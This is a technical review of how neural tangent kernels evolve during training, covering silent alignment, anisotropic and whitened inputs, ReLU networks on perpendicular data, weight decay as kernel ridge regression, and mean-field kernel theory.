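| Overlap A | Angle between v and β | Loss removed by the best fit along v | Time of the early phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% | 11.5 |
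| 0.1 | 59° | 26% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 64° | 71% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 55° | 89% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 25° | 99% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 0.5 |

A larger overlap increases c, which shortens the early phase, and reduces V_n, which slows the later one. The slowdown matters little when the overlap is large, because little of the loss remains by the later phase. At an overlap of 0.1, about three quarters of the loss remains when the network has fitted the direction v.

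Kernel-target alignment barely changes when the kernel's favoured direction turns. In the setting with A = 0.3 and 30 inputs, the alignment on a large training set is 0.67 for the isotropic kernel, 0.69 for I + vvᵀ and 0.73 for I + ββᵀ. The enlarged input direction dominates the kernel matrix in all three cases, so turning the favoured direction by 64° changes the alignment by only 0.04. In linear networks it is safer to track the top eigenvector of WᵀW directly.

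### The learned function is the same for every covariance

The kernel of this network changes shape while the loss is falling, so the silent alignment theorem does not apply. The trained network still matches the final-kernel predictor.

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, with fewer inputs than dimensions. Kernel regression with a kernel xᵀMx′ predicts with a coefficient vector MXα, where α is chosen to fit the training data. If M maps the span of the training inputs to itself, this coefficient vector lies in the span. Only one vector in the span fits the data, because the difference between two such vectors would lie in the span and be perpendicular to every training input, so it would be zero. Any other vector that fits the data is this one plus a component perpendicular to the span, so it is longer. Every such M therefore gives the same function, the one with the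 shortest coefficient vector that fits the data, called the minimum-norm solution.

The tangent kernel of a linear network that starts from small weights has this property throughout training, up to a remainder of order σ. Its matrix is |a|²I + WᵀW, and gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of W, so the favoured direction r stays in the span of those inputs as it moves from v to β. The remainder comes from the parts of the starting weights outside the span, which never change. The network's coefficient vector u²r also lies in the span and fits the data at the end of training, so it is the minimum-norm solution too. Atanasov and colleagues prove this for linear networks of any depth and any training inputs, and say that the agreement with the final kernel is peculiar to the linear case.

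The condition on M is necessary in general. For example, with training inputs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 2 and 1, the minimum-norm solution has coefficients (1, 1, 0) and predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0, 1). A kernel that gives extra weight to any direction within the first two coordinates makes the same prediction. If the kernel instead gives extra weight to the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, with M equal to the identity plus the projection onto it, the coefficients become (1, 1, 1/3) and the prediction rises to about 1.33. Gradient descent from small weights cannot produce this kernel from these training inputs, because their third coordinates are both zero.

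With more examples than dimensions, as in the simulation of Watanabe and colleagues, the inputs span the whole space and only sβ fits the targets, so the solution does not depend on the kernel.

The formula for the departure from the final-kernel predictor gives the same answer. In an overparameterized linear network, the regression weights k_t(x) K_t⁻¹ equal xᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹ throughout training, even though the kernel changes.

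Linear networks therefore show that an anisotropic covariance makes the kernel change direction during fitting, but they cannot show whether this change matters. Testing that requires a nonlinear network, as it does with whitened inputs.

### Power-law inputs and the hidden representation

A spiked covariance has one large variance, while the variances of natural images fall off gradually as a power of rank. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solved a two-layer linear network exactly for inputs of this kind. The network has as many outputs as inputs and an infinitely wide hidden layer:

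f(x) = (1/(γ0 N)) ∑_n a_n (w_n·x).

The first-layer weights start with standard deviation σ_w and the output weights with σ_a. The input variance along principal direction k is Λ_k, which falls as k^(−α). The target maps direction k to its own output direction with strength s_k, and s_k² falls as k^(−b).

Each input direction that the target uses is an eigenvector of the covariance, so the modes don't rotate. The kernel still changes shape, because the modes grow at different times. Nakamuta and Teramae tracked this change using the kernel of the hidden representation, xᵀGx′ with G = (1/N) ∑_n w_n w_nᵀ, which is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights. The k-th eigenvalue of this kernel is Λ_k G_kk.

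Let ξ_k be the average over hidden units of the product of the two layers' weights in mode k. It starts at zero, and the network has learned the mode when ξ_k = γ0 s_k. Two conserved quantities link G_kk to ξ_k. With S = σ_w² + σ_a²,

G_kk = σ_w² + ½(√(S² + 4ξ_k²) − S),

dξ_k/dt = (Λ_k/γ0)(s_k − ξ_k/γ0) √(S² + 4ξ_k²).

The first term of G_kk is the contribution of the random starting weights and the second is what the network has learned. How fast the spectrum falls with rank depends on which of them is larger and on how far training has progressed:

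| State of mode k | Learned part of G_kk | Exponent of the spectrum | Exponent for α = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights dominate | much smaller than σ_w² | α | 1 |
| Learning has recently begun | ξ_k²/S, proportional to (Λ_k s_k t)² | 3α + b | 4 |
| Learned, with γ0 s_k ≪ S | γ0² s_k²/S | α + b | 2 |
| Learned, with γ0 s_k ≫ S | γ0 s_k | α + b/2 | 1.5 |

The spectrum steepens at first because directions with more variance learn sooner. Early in learning, ξ_k is proportional to Λ_k, and G_kk contains the square of ξ_k. Combined with the initial factor of Λ_k, this gives an exponent of 3α. Once the weaker modes have caught up, the speed of learning no longer matters, and the spectrum relaxes to a slope that depends on the strengths of the inputs and the target. The steep stage and the exponent α + b both require σ_a to be much larger than σ_w, so that the first-layer weights can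 grow many times larger while the output weights barely grow. At large γ0 s_k, both layers grow and the exponent is α + b/2.

In the lazy regime, the spectrum has the same exponent α as the inputs. This happens if γ0 s_1 is much smaller than σ_w √(2σ_w² + σ_a²), because the learned part of G_kk then stays below σ_w² even for the strongest mode.

These exponents are limits that a network of practical size only roughly approaches. Nakamuta and Teramae simulated a network with 512 inputs and outputs, 8,192 hidden units and 4,096 examples, with α = b = 1, σ_w = 0.1, σ_a = 1 and γ0 s_1 = 2S. The measured spectra closely matched the exact solution. At these settings, the solution's exponent for the leading mode rises from 1 to about 3.7 and then falls to 1.6. At the end of training, the exponent is between about 1.4 and 1.8 across all 512 modes, so neither 2 nor 1.5 appears as a clear plateau.

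In this setting, the hundredth mode takes about 220 times as long as the first to reach 90% of its final strength, mostly because its input variance is a hundred times smaller. The network therefore fits the leading modes long before the kernel reaches its final shape in the others. This difference in timing does not affect the final function of a linear network, as with whitened inputs and several outputs.

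Nakamuta and Teramae also trained a ReLU network on the same kind of data, with the target still linear. In the feature-learning regime, the exponent moved from α to about α + b over a limited range of modes, starting with the strongest. In the lazy regime, it stayed near α. They measured the spectrum of the inputs to the hidden units, w_n·x, before the nonlinearity, so the result describes the first-layer weights rather than the hidden activations. Their lazy run was only moderately lazy. For its settings (σ_w = σ_a = 1 and γ0 s_1 = S/2), the linear theory predicts a final exponent of 1.25 at the leading mode and about 1.05 at the tenth.

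The exact solution assumes that the inputs and the target share the same principal directions, so it does not cover the rotation from Σβ to β. Nakamuta and Teramae leave the case of different principal directions to future work. There, the network would learn the modes at different times, and the modes would also rotate during learning.

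## Whitened and natural inputs in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, the final predictions do not depend on when the kernel settles, but in a ReLU network they can. Regression with a ReLU network's initial kernel generally gives a different function from regression with its final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues compared both predictors with trained networks on whitened, partly whitened and raw images.

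### ReLU networks on whitened images

In the first experiment, a two-layer ReLU network learned to separate 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The kernel-target alignment rose until about t = 50 and then stayed constant. The loss and the size of the kernel began to change only at about t = 300. On test images, regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A network with 100 hidden units and σ = 0.1 gave the same result on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes.

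Whitening makes the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images mutually perpendicular. It cannot do this for the digits, which have fewer pixels than there are images, so it only equalizes their variance across directions. Alignment preceded the fall in loss on both datasets, which suggests that silent alignment does not need perpendicular inputs.

Atanasov and colleagues also trained ReLU networks of several depths, with 100 units in each hidden layer, on 3,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images. The time before the loss fell scaled as σ^(2−L), as in linear networks. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the networks' outputs on 7,000 test images, and regression with the initial kernel again did not. To judge whether alignment came first, they marked the time at which the kernel had grown to 10% of its final size. This marker becomes less strict with depth. If all layers of an aligned network grow together,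 the loss has fallen by 19% at that time in a two-layer network and by 32% in a three-layer network.

Tanh networks behaved similarly on whitened digits from all ten classes. In the deeper networks, the loss fell in ten separate drops, one for each mode.

### Why the gradients change before the loss

A scaling argument explains why the kernel of any homogeneous network can change so early. Suppose the network has degree L, its weights have size σ and its targets have size 1. The first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are then of order σ^(L−1), and the second derivatives are of order σ^(L−2). At the start the errors are about as large as the targets, so the weights move at a speed of order σ^(L−1). This gives two relative rates of change:

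- The gradients change at the rate σ^(L−2) · σ^(L−1) / σ^(L−1) = σ^(L−2).
- The loss changes at the rate (σ^(L−1))² = σ^(2L−2).

The gradients therefore change faster than the output by a factor of σ^(−L). With σ = 0.1, the rates for the gradients and the output are about 1 and 0.01 in a two-layer network, and about 0.1 and 0.0001 in a three-layer network. A weight vector of length 0.1 only has to move a distance of about 0.1 to point in a very different direction, which changes the gradients completely while the output is still close to zero.

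Without this difference in speed, the network would eliminate its loss before the kernel had changed shape. The difference is not sufficient for silent alignment, though, because the rates describe only the start of training, and the gradients must also stop changing direction before the loss falls. The scaling argument holds for linear networks with anisotropic inputs, but their gradients are usually still changing direction when the loss begins to fall.

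### Partly whitened images

To isolate the effect of covariance, Atanasov and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with the covariance eigenvalues raised to different powers p. CIFAR-10 has a power-law spectrum, and its first principal direction has about 380 times the variance of its hundredth. This ratio falls to about 19 at p = ½, 4.4 at p = ¼ and 1 at p = 0.

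| Quantity | p near 0 (almost whitened) | p = 1 (raw) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | One sigmoidal drop | Falls on many different time scales |
| Kernel-target alignment | Quickly reaches its final value | Keeps changing while the loss falls |
| Size of the kernel | Grows quickly | Grows more slowly |
| Final-kernel predictor | Close to the network | Clearly departs from the network |
| Initial-kernel predictor | Worse than the final kernel | Much worse than the final kernel |

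The match with the final kernel improved steadily as p approached 0. This agrees with the formula for the departure, since on raw images the network fits the directions of high variance before its kernel reaches its final shape. Even at p = 1, the final kernel described the network much better than the initial one did.

The series is good evidence that covariance causes the mismatch, because the images, labels and architecture stay the same while the spectrum changes. But it covers only one architecture and one binary task. With 1,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, a smaller p also removes similarity between the training images, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the change in variance.

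### Wide ResNets

Atanasov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wide ResNet, a convolutional image classifier in which each block has a shortcut from its input to its output. The network had eight trainable layers and was trained on only 100 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. On whitened images, alignment finished before the kernel grew noticeably, and the final-kernel predictions correlated strongly with the network's outputs. On raw images, the loss fell substantially before the alignment reached its final value, and the correlation was weaker.

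The result held on whitened images over a range of depths and widths. Wider networks trained faster and their kernels grew by a smaller factor, but the final kernel remained a much better predictor than the initial one.

The scaling argument does not strictly apply to these networks. They are not homogeneous, because a block's shortcut and its main path contain different numbers of weight layers. Their starting weights were not uniformly small either. Atanasov and colleagues used σ = 0.3 for the intermediate blocks but σ = 6 for the first convolutional layer, because a smaller σ there made training less stable and the alignment worse. The experiment also used only 100 training images, so it provides little evidence about networks trained on a full dataset.

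### The optimizer's own kernel

The ResNets and the partial-whitening series used Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size η_j(t), based on the history of that weight's gradients. The kernel that governs the predictions is then

K(x, x′, t) = ∑_j η_j(t) ∂f(x)/∂θ_j ∂f(x′)/∂θ_j.

Adam uses a larger step size for weights with small gradients. Suppose the gradients of the output with respect to two weights have sizes 1 and 0.01, and Adam's step size is 100 times larger for the second weight. The second weight then contributes 0.0001 times as much as the first to the plain tangent kernel, but 0.01 times as much to Adam's kernel. The two kernels can therefore have different shapes and can stop changing at different times during training.

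Atanasov and colleagues measured only the plain kernel because their software did not support the other one. The match with the final kernel in these experiments is therefore an empirical finding that the silent alignment theorem does not explain. Adam may cause some of the mismatch on raw images, but it cannot by itself account for the improvement as p falls, because they used it for every p.

### Perpendicular inputs and the sign of the label

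For two-layer ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs, such as the whitened CIFAR-10 images, theory can follow training from start to finish. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, studied the network

f(x) = ∑_n a_n max(0, w_n·x)

with training inputs of length 1 and small starting weights that satisfy |a_n| = |w_n|. As in linear networks, a_n² − |w_n|² stays constant, so the output weight a_n never changes sign. With the loss averaged over examples, the response of unit n to training input x_i changes at the rate

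d(w_n·x_i)/dt = (1/P) a_n (y_i − f(x_i)) if w_n·x_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The other training inputs drop out because they are perpendicular to x_i. A unit that does not respond to an example therefore never starts to respond to it.

While the network's output is close to zero, a unit with positive a_n responds more and more strongly to the positively labelled examples it already responds to, and stops responding to those with negative labels. If a_n is negative, the opposite happens. Each unit turns towards a sum of y_i x_i over the examples that it responded to at the start and that have labels of one sign.

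Units that respond to every positive example from the start all turn to the same direction,

v₊ = ∑ y_i x_i over the examples with y_i > 0.

The corresponding direction for the negative labels is v₋ = ∑ |y_i| x_i. These two groups grow faster than the units that respond to only some of the examples. The total squared length u₊ of the positive group obeys

du₊/dt ≈ (2/P) u₊ (|v₊| − u₊),

which is the same sigmoid as in a whitened linear network. It rises at a time of about P ln(1/σ)/|v₊|. The negative group rises at P ln(1/σ)/|v₋|, so the network first fits the sign with the longer vector. It then lingers near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, until the other group has grown.

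Boursier and colleagues proved that for small enough σ the loss goes to zero. In the limit of small σ, the trained network computes

f(x) = max(0, v₊·x) − max(0, v₋·x).

Of all networks of this form that fit the data, it has the smallest sum of squared weights.

The demonstration used two points on a line, with target −1 at position −0.5 and target 1 at position 2. A constant second coordinate made the two inputs perpendicular. A network with 60 units needed about 5,000 steps to leave its starting point and about 11,000 to leave the intermediate saddle. The formula for these times predicts a ratio of 2. The network learned a function with slope 0.8 between the two points and 0.4 on either side, which requires smaller weights than the straight line that also fits both points.

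### The final kernel for perpendicular inputs

The tangent kernel at the end of this process follows directly from the weights. Write v̂₊ for v₊/|v₊|. Two inputs that both activate the positive group receive from it the kernel value

u₊ [(v̂₊·x)(v̂₊·x′) + x·x′],

and all other pairs receive zero from it. The negative group contributes in the same way. On the positive examples, the kernel matrix is u₊(I + y₊y₊ᵀ/|y₊|²), where y₊ is the column of positive targets. The vector y₊ is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue 2u₊, so the regression coefficients are y_i/(2u₊). Summing over the examples gives v₊·x for inputs that activate the group, and zero for all others.

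The final-kernel predictor is therefore exactly the function that the network learned. Unlike in the linear case, this agreement is informative, because the initial kernel gives a different function. For example, when the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, the network learns max(0, x_1 + x_2), where x_1 and x_2 are the input coordinates. The initial kernel is that of a very wide network whose first-layer weights are initially drawn from a normal distribution. The table compares the predictions for two new inputs.

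| New input | Trained network | Final kernel | Initial kernel | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | −1 |

With labels of both signs, the kernel does not grow by a single common factor after alignment, because one group grows before the other. The kernel-machine result still holds, because the kernel is zero between training points in different groups, and u₊ and u₋ cancel within each group.

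### Networks of ordinary width

This result requires a unit that responds to all the positive examples from the start, and another that responds to all the negative ones. A random unit responds to 500 given perpendicular inputs with probability 2^(−500), or less than 1 in 10^150. The network's width must therefore grow exponentially with the number of examples. The largest σ that the proof allows also shrinks exponentially with P. In simulations with larger σ, Boursier and colleagues still found solutions that seemed to have the smallest weights, but without the pause at the intermediate saddle.

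A network needs far fewer units just to fit the data. According to *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025), 47 units are enough to fit 1,000 perpendicular inputs with 99% probability, at any initialization scale, as long as each output weight starts at least as large as its unit's first-layer weight vector. The result also holds for nearly perpendicular inputs. Random inputs from a distribution with equal variance in every direction qualify if D is at least a constant times P², so for D = 3,072, P can be at most of order 55. If the training set itself is whitened, the inputs qualify for any P up to D.

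Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, worked out which function such a narrower network learns. In the limit of small σ, the loss stays on a plateau until one unit grows to full size and fits all the remaining examples to which it responds with the right sign. The other units then turn towards the examples that are left, and the process repeats. The logarithm of each unit's length grows at a rate equal to the length of its current sum of y_i x_i/P, so one can calculate the order and times of the drops in the loss without training. In a test with six units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times. For labels of bounded size, the solution's sum of squared weights is within a constant factor of the minimum.

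Even with perpendicular inputs, a network whose kernel changes at each of these steps need not learn the final-kernel predictor. One example has training inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), targets 2, 1 and 1, and two units with positive output weights. At the start of training, unit A responds to the first two inputs and unit B to the last two. A grows first and fits the first two examples, which removes 83% of the loss. B then fits the third example but keeps a tiny positive response to the second input.

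The derivative of a ReLU unit does not depend on how strongly the unit responds, so when B grows, the kernel values of the second input rise after the network has fitted that input. For the new input (−1, 1, 1), the trained network outputs 1, while the final kernel predicts 1.16.

Atanasov and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images. Its width falls in this intermediate range, so some departure from the final kernel is possible in theory. The departure in the experiment was small, possibly because σ = 0.1 is too large for separate steps to form.

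### Inputs that are not perpendicular

The early turn of the hidden units does not depend on perpendicular inputs. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed it for general data. While the output is negligible, a unit with direction w moves according to

D(w) = (1/P) ∑ y_i x_i over the examples to which the unit responds.

Units with positive output weights move uphill on the function w·D(w) over vectors w of length 1, and units with negative output weights move downhill. Both kinds stop where w is parallel to D(w). There is at most one such direction for each set of examples that can activate a unit together, and there are usually far fewer directions than sets.

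The theorem states that almost every unit either reaches one of these directions or stops responding to all examples within a time proportional to ln(1/σ), while its weights are still small. It assumes that the data are in general position and that w·D(w) has no saddle points. How small σ must be depends on the data but not on the width of the network. Anisotropic inputs can therefore satisfy the first condition for silent alignment in a ReLU network, but silent alignment also depends on whether the directions stay fixed while the units grow.

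They do with perpendicular inputs, up to the steps described above. Boursier and colleagues observed in simulations that units can turn while they grow if the inputs are not perpendicular. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) proved how this happens when the target is a single ReLU unit, max(0, β·x), and all training inputs lie within 45° of β. All units with positive output weights that respond to at least one example first turn to the average of y_i x_i, the correlation between inputs and targets, which is also the direction a linear network turns to first. They then grow as one tight bundle and turn towards β while the loss is falling. The bundle reaches its target component along each principal direction in order of variance, highest first.

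In the limit of small σ, all surviving units point along β. Every unit in this bundle responds to every training input, so the bundle behaves like a linear network on the training data. The final kernel is xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′ when both inputs activate the bundle and zero otherwise. Because the training inputs span the whole space, regression with this kernel recovers max(0, β·x) exactly. The kernel of a ReLU network can therefore change direction during fitting, and the final kernel can still reproduce the trained function, at least when the target is this simple. The mismatch on raw CIFAR-10 images must involve something this case leaves out, such as groups of units that respond to different examples.

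Chistikov and colleagues also trained networks with 200 units by ordinary gradient descent on up to 1,024 input dimensions. The largest angle between active units at the end of training was smaller for smaller σ, consistent with the theory. They showed that gradient flow does not always find the smallest weights that fit the data. For some sets of inputs, it finds a network whose active units all point in one direction, although a network with units in two directions fits the data with smaller weights. Boursier and colleagues had expected their minimum-weight result to also hold for inputs that are not perpendicular.

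Correlated inputs can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. In an example by Boursier and Flammarion, the inputs are close to (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their targets are close to 1, 0 and 1. Two units can fit these points with a V-shaped function. From small starting weights, however, all units with positive output weights turn to the same direction and respond to all three inputs, and no unit can then separate from the others. The network ends at the least-squares line, a constant of about 2/3, and about a third of the initial loss remains at any width. If the final kernel matrix were invertible, the remaining errors would keep changing the weights. The matrix is therefore singular, and the silent alignment theorem does not apply.

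*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) gives a similar result. Under a restricted model of the data, a network of any width trained from a small initialization ends close to the least-squares solution once the number of examples P exceeds roughly D³ ln D.

Early alignment also occurs in classification, but training ends differently. In a two-dimensional example with 50 units, *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) shows the units turning towards the positive or the negative class, or switching off, before the loss drops sharply twice. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that, when the classes' inputs point in broadly opposite directions, the weights grow without limit after alignment and their directions approach those that separate each class with the largest margin.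 Because the weights keep growing and their directions can keep changing, the kernel need not settle early.

All these proofs concern networks with two weight layers. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview that covers early alignment, describes the extension to deeper ReLU networks as widely open. The evidence for deeper ReLU networks and ResNets on whitened images is therefore experimental.

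## Weight decay and the final kernel

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, in addition to the gradient step. If a homogeneous network trains with weight decay until its weights stop changing, it is exactly a kernel predictor with its own final tangent kernel. The proof does not depend on the input covariance, the starting weights or when the kernel settled.

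### The stationary point

With the squared error averaged over P examples, weight decay amounts to minimizing

J(θ) = (1/2P) ∑_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + (λ/2)|θ|².

Let e_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the training errors, and suppose training has reached a point where the gradient of J is zero.

1. Setting the gradient to zero gives λθ = (1/P) ∑_i e_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ. The weights are a sum of the training gradients, each multiplied by the error on its example.

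2. Taking the inner product of both sides with ∂f(x)/∂θ, for any input x, turns the right side into kernel values:

 λ θ·∂f(x)/∂θ = (1/P) ∑_i K(x, x_i) e_i.

3. In a homogeneous network of degree κ, multiplying the weights by c multiplies f(x) by c^κ. Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity, θ·∂f(x)/∂θ = κf(x).

4. Substituting this on the left gives f(x) = k(x)e/(κλP).

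5. On the training inputs this reads κλP f = K(y − f). Solving for the errors gives e = κλP (K + κλP·I)⁻¹y, and therefore

 f(x) = k(x) (K + κλP·I)⁻¹ y.

This is kernel ridge regression with the final kernel and the constant κλP added to its diagonal. If the loss is a sum over examples instead of an average, the constant is κλ. The untrained output f_0 no longer appears, and K need not be invertible.

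The two-weight network f = aw with one example and target 1 provides a check on the formula. Its gradient is zero when a² = w² = 1 − λ. For λ = 0.1, the output is 0.9 and the kernel is a² + w² = 1.8. The formula gives the same output, 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9.

Anisotropic inputs do not disturb the result. In a two-layer linear network with target sβ·x, a nonzero stationary point has W = arᵀ for a unit vector r. With u² = |a|², the condition is

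Σ(sβ − u²r) = λr.

In one example, the variances along the two principal directions are 4.5 and 0.5, s = 1, λ = 0.1, and β lies halfway between the two directions. From small weights, the first layer initially turns to Σβ, 6° from the high-variance direction. It ends 40° from that direction, 5° short of β, so the kernel turns by 34° during training. The network's coefficients along the two directions end at 0.69 and 0.58, and ridge regression with the final kernel gives the same values. A kernel of equal size still aligned with Σβ would give 0.69 and 0.50. Without weight decay, both kernels would give the same function, so weight decay makes the kernel's shape matter even in a linear network.

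### How the network forgets its history

Under gradient flow with weight decay, the prediction on x obeys df(x)/dt = k_t(x)e_t/P − κλf(x). The solution is

f(x, t) = e^(−κλt) f_0(x) + (1/P) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−κλ(t−t′)) k_t′(x) e_t′ dt′.

Without weight decay, everything the network learned from an early kernel stays in the function. With weight decay, those contributions fade at the rate κλ, and the current kernel has to keep replacing them. The training errors drive this replacement, so they cannot reach zero. Weight decay also removes the imbalance between layers that gradient flow otherwise conserves. In a two-layer linear network, the imbalance aaᵀ − WWᵀ shrinks as e^(−2λt).

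This takes a long time when λ is small. For κ = 2 and λ = 0.0005, contributions take 1,000 units of time to fade by a factor of e, and the network may have fitted its training data long before then. A leftover gradient also matters more when λ is small. If the gradient of J still has length G, the prediction on x can differ from that of the final kernel by up to G√K(x, x)/(κλ). With the same κ and λ and K(x, x) = 1, G must be below 0.00001 to guarantee a difference below 0.01.

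Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, measured a related time scale, the number of steps their networks needed to come within 0.5% of their best test accuracy, and found that it grew as 1/λ. Some of their CIFAR-10 runs took 5,000 epochs or more, compared with the usual 300 or so. In some runs the accuracy fell after its peak, so convergence came later still. Ordinary training with a small λ may therefore stop well before the stationary point, and minibatch noise keeps the weights moving in any case.

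### Lazy networks with weight decay

A lazy network has a constant kernel only if there is no weight decay. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari showed that in the NTK parameterization at infinite width, the kernel of a network homogeneous of degree κ keeps its shape but shrinks as e^(−2(κ−1)λt), where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Their result relies on a conjecture about how products of derivatives scale with width. The factor follows from the usual scaling of a homogeneous network's kernel, which changes by c^(2κ−2) when the weights are multiplied by c, with c = e^(−λt) here. Eventually the kernel is so small that training can no longer offset the decay, and the outputs on the training set go to zero.

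Suppose κ = 2, λ = 0.01 and one eigenvalue of K/P is 1. The lazy network reaches about 98% of the target along that eigenvector by t = 8, then falls back to 50% by about t = 220. A model with κ = 1, such as linear regression, has a constant kernel and stays at 99%. The stationary formula still holds for the lazy network, but only trivially, with K = 0 and f = 0.

Networks of finite width need not collapse. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on 200 handwritten digits. Its training loss followed the theory until after the minimum, but the outputs did not go to zero at late times. The wide linear model with the single input 1 and target 1 shows why. If the learning rate γ0²N multiplies the loss gradient and the weights also decay at the rate λ, the model ends at

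f = 1 − λ/γ0 if λ < γ0, and at 0 otherwise.

In the NTK parameterization, γ0 is 1/√N, so for N = 10,000 the output ends at 0.9 when λ = 0.001 and at zero when λ = 0.02. For any fixed λ, the output goes to zero as N grows. If γ0 stays fixed instead, the output has a nonzero limit at infinite width.

### The mean-field theory of kernel evolution

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, developed a theory that predicts how the kernel changes in an infinitely wide network with fixed γ0. For one hidden layer, each hidden unit has an output weight a and a response h_i = w·x_i to each training input. With the loss summed over examples, these obey

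da/dt = γ0 ∑_j e_j φ(h_j) − λa,

dh_i/dt = γ0 ∑_j e_j a φ′(h_j) x_i·x_j − λh_i.

The only influence of the other units is through the errors e_j, which depend on the average of aφ(h_j) over all units. At infinite width this average is no longer random. One can therefore guess the errors over time, simulate a sample of units with random starting values, compute new errors from their average, and repeat until the two agree. The same sample gives the kernel,

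K(x_i, x_j) = ⟨φ(h_i)φ(h_j)⟩ + ⟨a²φ′(h_i)φ′(h_j)⟩ x_i·x_j,

where the angle brackets denote the average over units. In deeper networks, each layer's equations also contain the kernels of the neighbouring layers and a correction for the correlation between forward and backward signals.

For whitened inputs and linear units without weight decay, the theory reduces to one equation for the length of the error vector. The solution changes from an exponential curve to a sigmoid as γ0 grows. For a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten CIFAR-10 images, the predicted kernels matched the measured ones almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above.

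Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the derivation as not entirely rigorous, and it assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows. For P examples and T time steps, the computation uses matrices with PT rows and takes time proportional to (PT)³. With 300 examples and 100 steps, the matrices have 30,000 rows. The method is faster than training a network only if the network's width is much larger than PT.

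In the same work, Bordelon and Pehlevan stated that the final predictor of a homogeneous network trained with weight decay is ridge regression with the final tangent kernel, as the stationarity argument implies. They also showed in ReLU networks of width 1,000 that a larger γ0 gives a lower final training loss and a final kernel more aligned with the targets.

### Adaptive kernel predictors

Lauditi and colleagues used this theory to calculate the final kernel and its predictions without training a network. They call this kernel an adaptive kernel because, unlike the initial kernel, it depends on the targets.

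Lauditi and colleagues' main test used a two-layer network of width 5,000 and 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. With weight decay, regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs on test images. Without weight decay, the network was not a kernel predictor. The stationarity argument is exact at any width, so the first result mainly confirms that training came close to a stationary point. The second result is more informative because it shows that the kernel was still changing shape while the network fitted the data. They attribute this to the starting weights, whose influence persists without weight decay. That explanation fits their network, whose weights start at order 1, but networks with small starting weights and whitened inputs come close to the final-kernel predictor even without weight decay, through silent alignment.

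Lauditi and colleagues also studied gradient flow with added random noise. The weights never settle, but their long-run distribution is known, and at infinite width the output is again a kernel predictor. The matrix to invert is Φ + λT·I, where Φ holds the average product of the last hidden layer's activations for each pair of inputs and T is the strength of the noise. For fixed activations, the output weights are normally distributed with the ridge regression solution as their mean. For whitened inputs and linear units, the learned kernels grow only along the label direction, and each layer multiplies their size in that direction by the same factor. With three hidden layers, γ0 = 1, λ = 1, a label vector of length 1 and very weak noise, the sizes are 1.38, 1.91 and 2.63, compared with 1 before training.

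On images of airplanes and automobiles, with γ0 = 0.3, both adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the lazy kernel for most training set sizes. The lazy kernel did better in a narrow range at small P, which Lauditi and colleagues explain by overfitting. The lazy kernel here was Φ for an untrained wide network, which omits the first layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. The gap in test loss therefore combines the benefit of learning with the difference between two kinds of kernel.

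### The earlier result and the choice of kernel

The idea of a trained network as regression with a learned kernel goes back at least to Dou and Liang (2019), in *Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels*. They showed that at any stationary point of the squared error, without weight decay, a two-layer ReLU network is the best least-squares fit among all functions that a kernel built from its hidden units can represent. This is because the derivative with respect to an output weight a_n is zero only if ∑_i e_i max(0, w_n·x_i) = 0, so no reweighting of the hidden units would reduce the error.

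When the network fits a finite training set exactly, this condition constrains it very little, because all the errors are zero and many other functions fit equally well. Dou and Liang therefore added weight decay and let λ go to zero. In that limit the network becomes ridgeless kernel regression with the kernel of the learned hidden units.

Their kernel is not the tangent kernel, yet both descriptions are correct. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is homogeneous of degree 1 in the weights of each single layer. Applying the stationarity argument to layer ℓ alone gives

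f(x) = k_ℓ(x) (K_ℓ + λP·I)⁻¹ y,

where K_ℓ is that layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. A network with L layers is therefore ridge regression with L different kernels, and also with their sum. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.1, each layer's kernel is 0.9 and gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

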